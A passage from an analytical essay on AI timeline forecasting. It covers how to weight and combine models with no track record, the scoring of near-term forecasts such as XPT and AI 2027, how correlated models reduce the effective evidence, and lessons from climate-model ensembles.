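The anchors may still have placed AC roughly correctly. If SAR arrives in 2027, AC probably arrives then or earlier, which fits Kokotajlo's 10–90% range from August. The agreement between his methods was evidence about how much effective compute AC needs. The November evidence did not contradict this, but it did contradict the methods' shared account of how quickly developers were approaching that amount.

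One forecast that was too slow is also no reason to expect such models to underestimate the pace of progress in general. *AI 2027* had mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. The December 2025 revision reduced the early research speed-ups, which seemed sensible for the timeline as a whole but apparently made this part less accurate. Using METR's figures, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

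Kokotajlo's August forecast would have used the agreement better by narrowing the range for AC's compute requirement while leaving the uncertainty about research feedback as wide as before. That would have required assigning separate probabilities, within each of the three runs, to different versions of the shared equations, including some with stronger feedback, rather than adding a fourth anchor to the same model.

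## How to weight models that have no track record

Weather forecasters can weight their models by how well each one predicted past weather, but nobody can do this for timeline models because TAI has never arrived. The weights still matter a great deal. In Epoch AI's pool, they affected the result far more than the choice between linear and logarithmic pooling did. People who combine timeline models can weight them all equally, or weight each one by how plausible its assumptions are, how much they trust its modellers, how accurate its inputs are, or how well it forecasts nearer events.

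### Equal weights

Equal weights may look like a refusal to choose, but they have a good record. People who combine economic forecasts have found for decades that a simple average is hard to beat, even with weights fitted to past performance. One reason is that the fitted weights contain errors of their own. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the better forecast and 2 for the worse. If the better one gets weight *w*, the average has an error variance of

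w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 2

Giving the better forecast two thirds of the weight minimizes the error, at 0.67. Equal weights give 0.75, only an eighth more, but giving two thirds to the worse forecast by mistake gives 1.00. In this example, the two-thirds weighting therefore beats equal weights on average only if you can pick the better forecast more than three times out of four.

The XPT provides some evidence for simple pooling. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. This supports combining forecasters, and gives weaker support for weighting them equally. Where track records exist, selecting the best forecasters can help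 a lot. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with professional forecasters, on a scale where zero is a tie. The ten best programs together scored −0.26, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

With only five models, an equally weighted forecast also depends heavily on how the list was drawn up. Epoch AI's list had three outside-view models, which together would get 60% of the weight and lower the pooled probability for 2050 from 29% to 20%. If Epoch AI had entered Cotra's conservative and aggressive variants as separate models, biological anchors would have received three-sevenths of the weight instead of one-fifth.

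### Assumptions, trust and inputs

Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions were to be accurate. That question favours models that make few assumptions. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, ten assumptions have a 35% chance of all being true, while two have an 81% chance. But a model with ten explicit assumptions may be more useful, because other people can check and replace them. A false assumption may also barely affect the date the model forecasts. The staff would learn more from asking how far that date would move if an assumption were false than from asking whether the assumption is true.

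The staff weighted the human forecasters mainly by how much they trusted them. Epoch AI explained that most respondents already knew Samotsvety and Metaculus and thought well of their forecasting, and those two sources received 63% of the weight. The respondents disagreed more about the survey of AI researchers, partly because it was the only source that relied on people opting in. Samotsvety's and Metaculus's records on shorter-term questions gave some reason to trust them, but Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody knew how accurate Metaculus users were about AI over the long term.

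Checking inputs is more objective. One reason the staff gave brain emulation so little weight was that Sandberg's model relied on computing projections that had since turned out wrong. The same test would count against biological anchors, which badly underestimated the growth of effective compute. The right response to a bad input is to correct it and rerun the model, not to lower the model's weight. Halving the weight on biological anchors, and sharing the freed weight among the other models in proportion to their existing weights, would cut the pooled probability for 2050 from 29% to 20%. This would move the pooled date later, whereas correcting the input would move it earlier, because computing power and algorithms improved faster than Cotra expected. Once the known errors are corrected, weights should reflect only the remaining doubts.

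### What waiting until 2030 would settle

The method Davidson used to adjust the weights on his trial definitions, an application of Bayes' rule, also works for Epoch AI's pool. Biological anchors gave TAI an 8% chance by 2030 and semi-informative priors gave it 6%. If TAI has not arrived by then, their weights of 0.50 and 0.28 become

0.50 × 0.92 = 0.460 and 0.28 × 0.94 = 0.263

The ratio of the weight on biological anchors to the weight on semi-informative priors falls from 1.79 to 1.75. Across all five models, the weight on biological anchors falls from 0.50 to 0.49. If TAI has not arrived by 2050, the ratio is 1.06, so biological anchors still has slightly more weight.

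When every forecaster thought an event unlikely, its failure to happen is weak evidence about whose forecasts are better. For example, one XPT question, which resolves in 2030, is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, whereas if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

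Waiting is a much better test of forecasts of early dates. The Direct Approach now gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030. If TAI has not arrived by then, equal weights on that model and biological anchors should shift to about two to one in favor of biological anchors. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave AC a 90% chance by April 2030, and Lifland's gave it roughly 50%. If AC has not arrived by that date, Kokotajlo's weight should fall about fivefold relative to Lifland's. Anyone deciding how to prepare for TAI needs weights well before 2030.

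### Spending and other intermediate quantities

Forecasts of training costs let us compare forecasters sooner. For the most expensive training run of 2025, Cotra projected $1 billion and the XPT superforecasters' answers implied $42 million, compared with an estimated $400 million for GPT-4.5. If both forecasts have normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the GPT-4.5 estimate is about five times as likely under Cotra's forecast as under the superforecasters'. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, it is 1.5 times as likely. Either ratio is far more informative than the 1.02 we would get by waiting until 2030 to compare biological anchors with semi-informative priors.

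METR's time horizon may provide another early test. In the 2026 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. By May 2026, a model had reached 3.1 hours at that success rate, less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 2019 to 2025 trend for tasks completed with 50% success at a little under two doublings a year. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours with 80% success in early 2027. However, the measurement may be too noisy to show when that happens. METR's tests contain few very long tasks, and its 95% interval for one model released in early 2026 ran from 5 to 66 hours at 50% success.

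Intermediate quantities such as spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress are a limited basis for weights because they test only a compute model's projection of supply, not its estimate of how much computation TAI requires. Two models with the same projection of supply would make identical forecasts of all three quantities even if their estimates of the requirement differed by a factor of a million. Time horizons and benchmarks come closer to testing the requirement, but only for models that link them to it.

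Semi-informative priors is even harder to score, because it makes no forecast of what AI will be able to do before AGI. It takes spending as an input, so unexpectedly high spending changes its output without counting against its method. To compare it with a compute model on benchmark results, someone would first have to guess what results it implies.

### What the short-range scores show

The XPT's resolved questions include the scores of AI systems on three benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also include a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The forecasters gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

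| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are not independent, because faster progress in language models contributed to all of them. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would treat them as independent and favour the experts by about 65 to one. Taking the fourth root of that product counts them as a single piece of evidence and gives about three to one.

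Even the larger ratio would hardly change a combined timeline. The two groups' survey answers for AGI by 2070 were 13% and 25%, which average 19% with equal weights. Weighting the second group three to one raises the average to 22%, and 65 to one raises it to just under 25%. Both groups expected too little progress, so the best corrected forecast may lie outside the range of their answers, and a weighted average can't fall outside that range.

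The experts' advantage also disappears when questions on other subjects are included. Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. The climate and AI experts were mostly different people, but the pattern suggests that specialists may simply be more optimistic about technology, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

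Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. That is modestly encouraging for compute models, which mostly extend trends. But the formulas did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

A group with much earlier timelines did better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, recruited mostly through an AI newsletter and social media, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030:

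| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
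| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Within this group, the scores gave no reason to prefer early timelines. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's benchmarks but disagree about how much benchmarks matter, and therefore about timelines, citing Lifland and Erdil as examples.

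Todd also scored his own forecasts in his 18-month comparison of groups. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd suggests that taking AI company leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have worked well. He attributes many of his errors to expecting the faster trend since 2024 to slow down again.

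A forecaster who was accurate one year may not be accurate the next. Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters of 2025. In January 2026, her median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, up from about five, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by August another of her predictions for the year also seemed to have failed. She had predicted that AI would still play games such as *Pokémon* worse than a typical ten-year-old.

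### How *AI 2027* scored

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because it gave numbers and dates for the stages before its main milestones. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the predicted pace, but the results behind that figure varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by about a fifth of the predicted amount by mid-2025, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion.

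The overall grade also depended on how the predictions were weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computation, which grew mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, whereas averaging by category gave 58–66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories because they were most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computation, and growth in computation is weak evidence of that.

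By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues, who were grading their own work, had raised the grade to 70–90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. An outside project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, follows 53 of the predictions. It also found that most of the capability predictions were running late, but the pattern was different for safety, security and governance.

### From near-term accuracy to arrival dates

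Kokotajlo uses the grade to forecast. He writes a detailed path to the milestone, later checks whether events are following it, and stretches or shortens the rest to match the pace so far. At 75% of the scenario's pace, he gets AC in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Both dates fit a path that takes about 21 months at full pace, starting from the scenario's publication in April 2025. With a 21-month path, the 70–90% range gives dates between March and October 2027, and February's 65% gives December 2027.

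The best argument that near-term accuracy carries over to forecasts of the milestone is that if one process leads there from today's systems, a forecaster who has been right about its early stages has probably understood something about the later ones. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly counts the impressive forecasting records of some people with short timelines as a reason to take them seriously.

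The method assumes that the later stages keep the same relative pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computation and research staff to slow, and allowing for this moved the start of the scenario's rapid takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's August model tracked the early stages closely but still underestimated how quickly AI would start to speed up research.

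We lack direct evidence that accuracy carries over. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted XPT participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found almost no correlation between accuracy and views on existential risk by 2100. This evidence is only indirect, because those views concern catastrophe rather than arrival dates. Hadshar points out more generally that nobody has tested superforecasters over periods as long as the one to 2070.

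The main objection is that success on benchmarks can come well before useful work, so a forecaster could be right about every benchmark and still be wrong by years about when AI can replace a programmer. Naam estimates that extending METR's trend gave the best AI of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company, which is about 12 minutes. The comparison may exaggerate the gap. For example, if a fifth of the real tasks were impossible, even a perfect system would only just reach 80%.

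Forecasters have predicted some economic effects better than they predicted benchmark results. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This is weak evidence of skill, because assuming no change is usually a safe forecast for the whole economy over 18 months, and a result that almost everyone expected doesn't help us choose between forecasters. Forecasters also badly underestimated AI revenue, which is another economic effect. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

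The evidence that should set the weights depends on the milestone. Benchmarks, revenue and measured speed-ups are fairly direct evidence about AC, but much less direct evidence about TAI defined by a 15% rise in world output, which other bottlenecks could delay. A forecaster who has earned extra weight on AC has therefore not yet earned it on TAI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions about AI progress and see what they believe about other topics. The institute may soon be able to measure how strongly accuracy in one area correlates with accuracy in another, by scoring forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and employment separately.

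## Whether agreement between the models is independent evidence

Agreement between timeline models is weaker evidence when the models share inputs, authors or expectations. If five models all use the same wrong number, they will all be wrong, and weighting them differently will not correct the error. Combining such models as if they were independent gives too narrow a range of dates.

Suppose a forecaster starts from the 11% probability that the semi-informative priors report gives for TAI by 2050, and the biological anchors model raises it to 47%. A second compute model then provides equally strong evidence. The probability rises to 86% if the two models' errors are unrelated, but stays at 47% if the second model is a copy of the first.

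### What correlated forecasts are worth

A set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, as Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. For *n* equally good forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, that smaller number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes the derivation, which finds the number of independent experts, *m*, that would leave a decision-maker as uncertain as *n* correlated experts do. If each forecast has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* correlated forecasts has a variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n, and the average of *m* independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

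| Correlation of errors | Two models | Five models | Ten models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Five models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 give about as much information as 1.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that figure above 1.25. If each model's date has a standard error of ten years, the average of five models has a standard error of 4.5 years if they are independent and 9.2 years if their correlation is 0.8.

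The limit exists because averaging removes only the errors that the models do not share. Suppose each model's date contains a shared error with a standard deviation of eight years and a separate error with a standard deviation of four. The variances are 64 and 16, so the correlation between any two dates is 64/80, or 0.8. Adding models shrinks the separate error towards zero but leaves the shared error at eight years. With a correlation of 0.8, the second model in the opening example would raise the probability from 47% to only 52%, if the evidence is normally distributed. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising how little an extra correlated expert usually adds.

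The formula assumes normally distributed errors, equally accurate forecasts, the same correlation between every pair, and no common tendency to be early or late. It can still be a good approximation. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) shows that an equal-correlation model explains how quickly the average of professional economic forecasts improves as more forecasters join. But economists can estimate the correlation from past errors, and timeline modellers have no past errors to use. They can't estimate it from how closely the models' dates agree, because two models can agree either because they share errors or because both are right. The correlation is also unlikely to be the same for every pair. Davidson's original model uses Cotra's compute requirement, so its errors are probably more correlated with hers than the Direct Approach's errors are.

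### Common data, common structure and a shared expectation

Shared data is the easiest source of dependence to see. Suppose two models have compute requirements of 10³² and 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Both start from the largest training run of 2020, about 10²³ FLOP, and use a growth rate for effective compute of 3.6-fold a year, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra and Davidson. The second row of the table uses the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year instead.

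| Yearly growth | Needs 10³² FLOP | Needs 10³⁶ FLOP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 2036 | 2043 | 2040 |
| 10.7-fold | 2029 | 2033 | 2031 |

The two models use the same growth rate, so they are not fully independent evidence, even though their requirements differ by a factor of 10,000. An error in that rate makes both dates too late, by nine years on average. The original seven-year gap between the dates would not have revealed the error.

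When two models share an uncertain estimate, such as Cotra's compute requirement or her rate of algorithmic progress, their agreement is weaker evidence because an error in the estimate would affect both. Sharing a well-measured number, such as the price of chips, does little harm.

Models can also share a structure. All the compute models assume that more effective compute leads to TAI, and most compare the compute required with the compute available. If researchers reach TAI by using computation in a quite different way, all of these models would fail even with perfect data.

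The third source of dependence is a shared expectation about the date. A modeller who already thinks TAI is about 30 years away may consider inputs that imply five or 100 years implausible and adjust them. Two modellers who share this expectation can produce the same date from different data and equations. This dependence is hard to find by comparing their inputs, because large differences between them may cancel out.

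Agreement that is too close may be a sign that the models are not independent. In the earlier example, each model had a separate error with a standard deviation of four years, so five such models should typically give dates spread over about nine years. All five would land within two years of each other less than 1% of the time.

One reader called the forecasts in Epoch's 2023 review an "echo chamber" and asked Epoch to adjust for how much the methods influenced one another. On another forum, a reader of *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were.

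Suppose the errors of Samotsvety, Metaculus, Cotra and Karnofsky correlate at 0.8, while the survey of AI researchers is independent of them and equally accurate. By the formula, the four are together worth 1.18 independent forecasts, only slightly more than the survey alone. Adjusting for this would raise the survey's weight from Epoch's 8% to 46%, and a linear pool would give TAI by 2050 a probability of about 49% instead of 57%. Epoch's staff had reasons to think the survey less reliable, so 46% is probably too high. But 8% makes sense only if the survey is much less accurate than the others or shares most of their errors.

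The semi-informative priors model also contains some of Cotra's numbers, so giving it more weight, as the reader who complained of an echo chamber preferred, would help less than it seems. Even an independent forecast deserves more weight only if it is reasonably accurate.

### Yudkowsky's charge against biological anchors

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model produced a date that was already expected. He cites the writer Charles Platt's half-joking law that forecasters always place strong AI 30 years in the future. The model's median was about 2050, roughly 30 years after publication. When the imaginary Open Philanthropy mentions its estimate that algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, Yudkowsky suggests that adjustable parameters like this one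 allow the model to produce a 30-year forecast.

Yudkowsky also thought the method itself was wrong, so Cotra's use of several anchors did not reassure him: "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you". He expected the builders of AGI to use computation in a way that no comparison with the brain would capture. His objection is to the structure the anchors share, so it would apply even if nobody had tuned anything.

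Karnofsky replied that past forecasts do not fit Platt's law very closely, and that a trend line through them would predict a later date than Cotra's. People who used the report also reached different conclusions. Karnofsky's own median was about 40 years away, and he knew several people whose medians were 15 years or less. He added that if TAI arrives by the middle of this century, "a few decades" will have been a reasonable forecast for the past few decades, so making the same kind of forecast was not much of a mark against the report. He also said that Cotra estimated when one expensive route to TAI would become affordable, without assuming that modern deep learning would produce it, and that researchers might find a cheaper route first.

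Another reply comes from the imaginary Open Philanthropy in the dialogue itself, which says that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years. If the method always put AI 30 years away, it would have given earlier dates in those years, so a stable date would count against Platt's law. Yudkowsky is unconvinced, because someone who already knows what happened can choose which past trends to extend.

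Later evidence is mixed. The parameter Yudkowsky singled out proved the least accurate, and Cotra's adjustment to the measured rate had made her forecast later. This is consistent with tuning towards a respectable date, although she gave technical reasons for the adjustment. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected social pressure towards later dates at Open Philanthropy, but admitted that this is hard to falsify. The structural objection has less support so far. Astral Codex Ten finds that no paradigm change has yet broken the link between computation and progress.

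Correcting the growth rates gives a new date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten remarks that this date matches the current mood, so the suspicion of tuning remains. The date is more credible because Crox took the rates from Epoch's measurements, which left less room for choice than the parameters behind the AI Futures Project's three matching runs of August 2026. The project's modellers acknowledged that they may have been biased.

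### How climate scientists treat related models

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem for longer, with many more models. They often average projections from dozens of models from different institutions, but modelling groups share literature, data and sections of code. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, warn that near-copies bias an equally weighted average, and that agreement may not mean a result is robust. They also cite evidence that choosing models by performance alone can give a worse average than choosing them at random.

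*On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) compared how 24 models simulated the climate of the 20th century. It found that the effective number of models was much smaller than 24 and that each additional model added less new information. Similarities between models from the same institution were only part of the reason, because there were similarities across the whole collection.

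One way to identify related models is to trace their history. *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023) describes a genealogy that sorts 167 climate models into 12 families based on the code for their atmospheric physics. Models in the same family tend to give similar results. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma et al., 2023) found that weighting models by family or code partly reconciled two generations of models that disagreed about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

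The other way is to compare outputs. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, give model *i* a weight proportional to

e^(−(Dᵢ/a)²) / (1 + sum over all other models *j* of e^(−(Sᵢⱼ/b)²))

Dᵢ is the model's distance from past observations, and Sᵢⱼ is its distance from model *j*. The constants *a* and *b* set how small these distances must be to count as close. If a model has one exact copy and no other near relatives, the denominator is 2, so the model and its copy each get half the weight that one of them would get alone.

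With these weights, average projected warming by the end of the century under high emissions fell from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C. Most of this drop came from the top of the fraction, because some models that projected high warming had reproduced the past poorly. In a test that treated older models as the truth, the weights improved the projections' skill by about 17% on average.

Timeline modellers cannot copy this method directly, because they have no past arrivals of TAI from which to calculate Dᵢ. Comparing outputs would not reliably identify related models either. Climate models produce detailed maps of temperature and air pressure, and related models often share distinctive errors in them. A timeline model produces one smooth curve, and two such curves could match because one was copied from the other, by coincidence, or because both are right. It is more practical to trace where each model's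 inputs came from, because there are few compute models and their authors usually give their sources. But which models are related depends on the input. Davidson's original model should be grouped with biological anchors for the compute requirement, while its updated version should be grouped with the Direct Approach for growth rates.

### What agreement can still show

Philosophers disagree about how much evidence agreement between climate models provides. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker examines several arguments for trusting a prediction because models agree on it, and concludes that none of them works for today's climate models. She argues that their agreement on an interesting hypothesis does not show that the hypothesis is likely to be true, or that scientists should be significantly more confident in it.

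Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, argues that agreement can be evidence when it comes with other support. She considers 14 climate models that differ in many details but share a "causal core", the warming effect of greenhouse gases. They all reproduce the warming of the late 20th century, and scientists have independent evidence for many of their assumptions. Together, these facts support the causal core. Her argument does not require the models to be as unrelated as the thirteen methods that the physicist Jean Perrin used to establish Avogadro's number.

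Lloyd's argument applies better to the mechanism in the compute models than to the dates they forecast. Several of the models share the idea that more training computation makes AI more capable, and experiments on scaling support it separately, which is a reason to trust it. Lloyd herself distinguishes explanation from prediction, using measles as an example. Exposure to the virus explains every case but is a poor predictor of who will fall ill. Similarly, Cotra was right about scaling but probably wrong about the date by decades.

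Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the hypotheses being compared exclude one another. "TAI by 2050" and "no TAI by 2050" meet this condition, but "computation drives progress" and "algorithms drive progress" can both be true, so agreement among models that include both is weak evidence about their relative importance.

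Models that use the same data can still test whether a conclusion depends on model structure, which is the best reply to the charge that they are not independent. Davidson's original model and biological anchors share a compute requirement, but their medians are ten years apart. Part of that gap comes from the feedback from automation in Davidson's model, so this feature affects the forecast. More recently, the Direct Approach and an updated version of Davidson's model both used Epoch's growth data and produced dates within about a year of each other. Because they use different equations and set the requirement differently, their agreement suggests that the date does not depend much on these choices if Epoch's growth rates are right and continue.

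This is a reason for researchers to spend their time checking the growth rates. But rapid growth also brings the models' dates closer together. A thousandfold difference in the requirement separates two dates by 5.4 years at growth of 3.6-fold a year, but by only 2.9 years at 10.7-fold. Two models can therefore agree on the year while differing greatly on how much computation TAI needs, so their agreement is poor evidence that either requirement is right.

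### Allowing for dependence

The most direct remedy is to pool the models' inputs before averaging their outputs. Modellers would collect every separate estimate of, say, algorithmic progress, combine them into one distribution, and use that distribution in every model. Each measurement would count once, however many models use it. They would then average the results across models with different structures.

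In the earlier example, the two models that assumed 3.6-fold growth gave dates of 2036 and 2043, seven years apart. If both allow for growth of either 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold, their dates run from 2029 to 2043. The original pool missed this wider range because each model used a single value for growth. Hobbhahn, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, similarly thought the biological anchors model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities such as the pace of algorithmic progress.

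Judgement-based forecasts rarely have replaceable inputs, so the alternative is to discount near-duplicates. The simplest way is to give each family an equal share of the weight and divide that share among its members. Calculating a separate correlation for every pair would look more precise but could easily do worse. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that simple methods often perform well when records are short, because estimating skill and correlation introduces its own errors.

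*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that adding experts generally improved an estimate much more than adding methods from the same experts. The experts were estimating correlations rather than dates, but the result is a reason to prefer a new team's model to a fourth method from an existing team.

Any remaining dependence between the models means the forecast range should be wider. Someone who has treated *n* models as independent measurements should multiply the standard error by the square root of 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the models' errors. For five models, the factor is 1.7 if *r* is 0.5 and 2.1 if *r* is 0.9, so a rough guess at the correlation is good enough. Agreement does not narrow a linear pool, so its users only have to add the shared errors that the separate curves leave out. If the pooled curve has a standard deviation of ten years,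 and every model omits the same independent error with a standard deviation of eight years, the corrected standard deviation is 12.8 years.

A wider range does not require a later median. Yudkowsky argues that being unsure of an early forecast is not a reason to move towards a later one, since the forecast could be wrong in either direction. One way to keep the median fixed is to widen the range by the same factor on both sides of it. For example, if a forecast has a median ten years away and an 80% range of five to 20 years, doubling the range's width on a logarithmic scale gives 2.5 to 40 years and leaves the median at ten.
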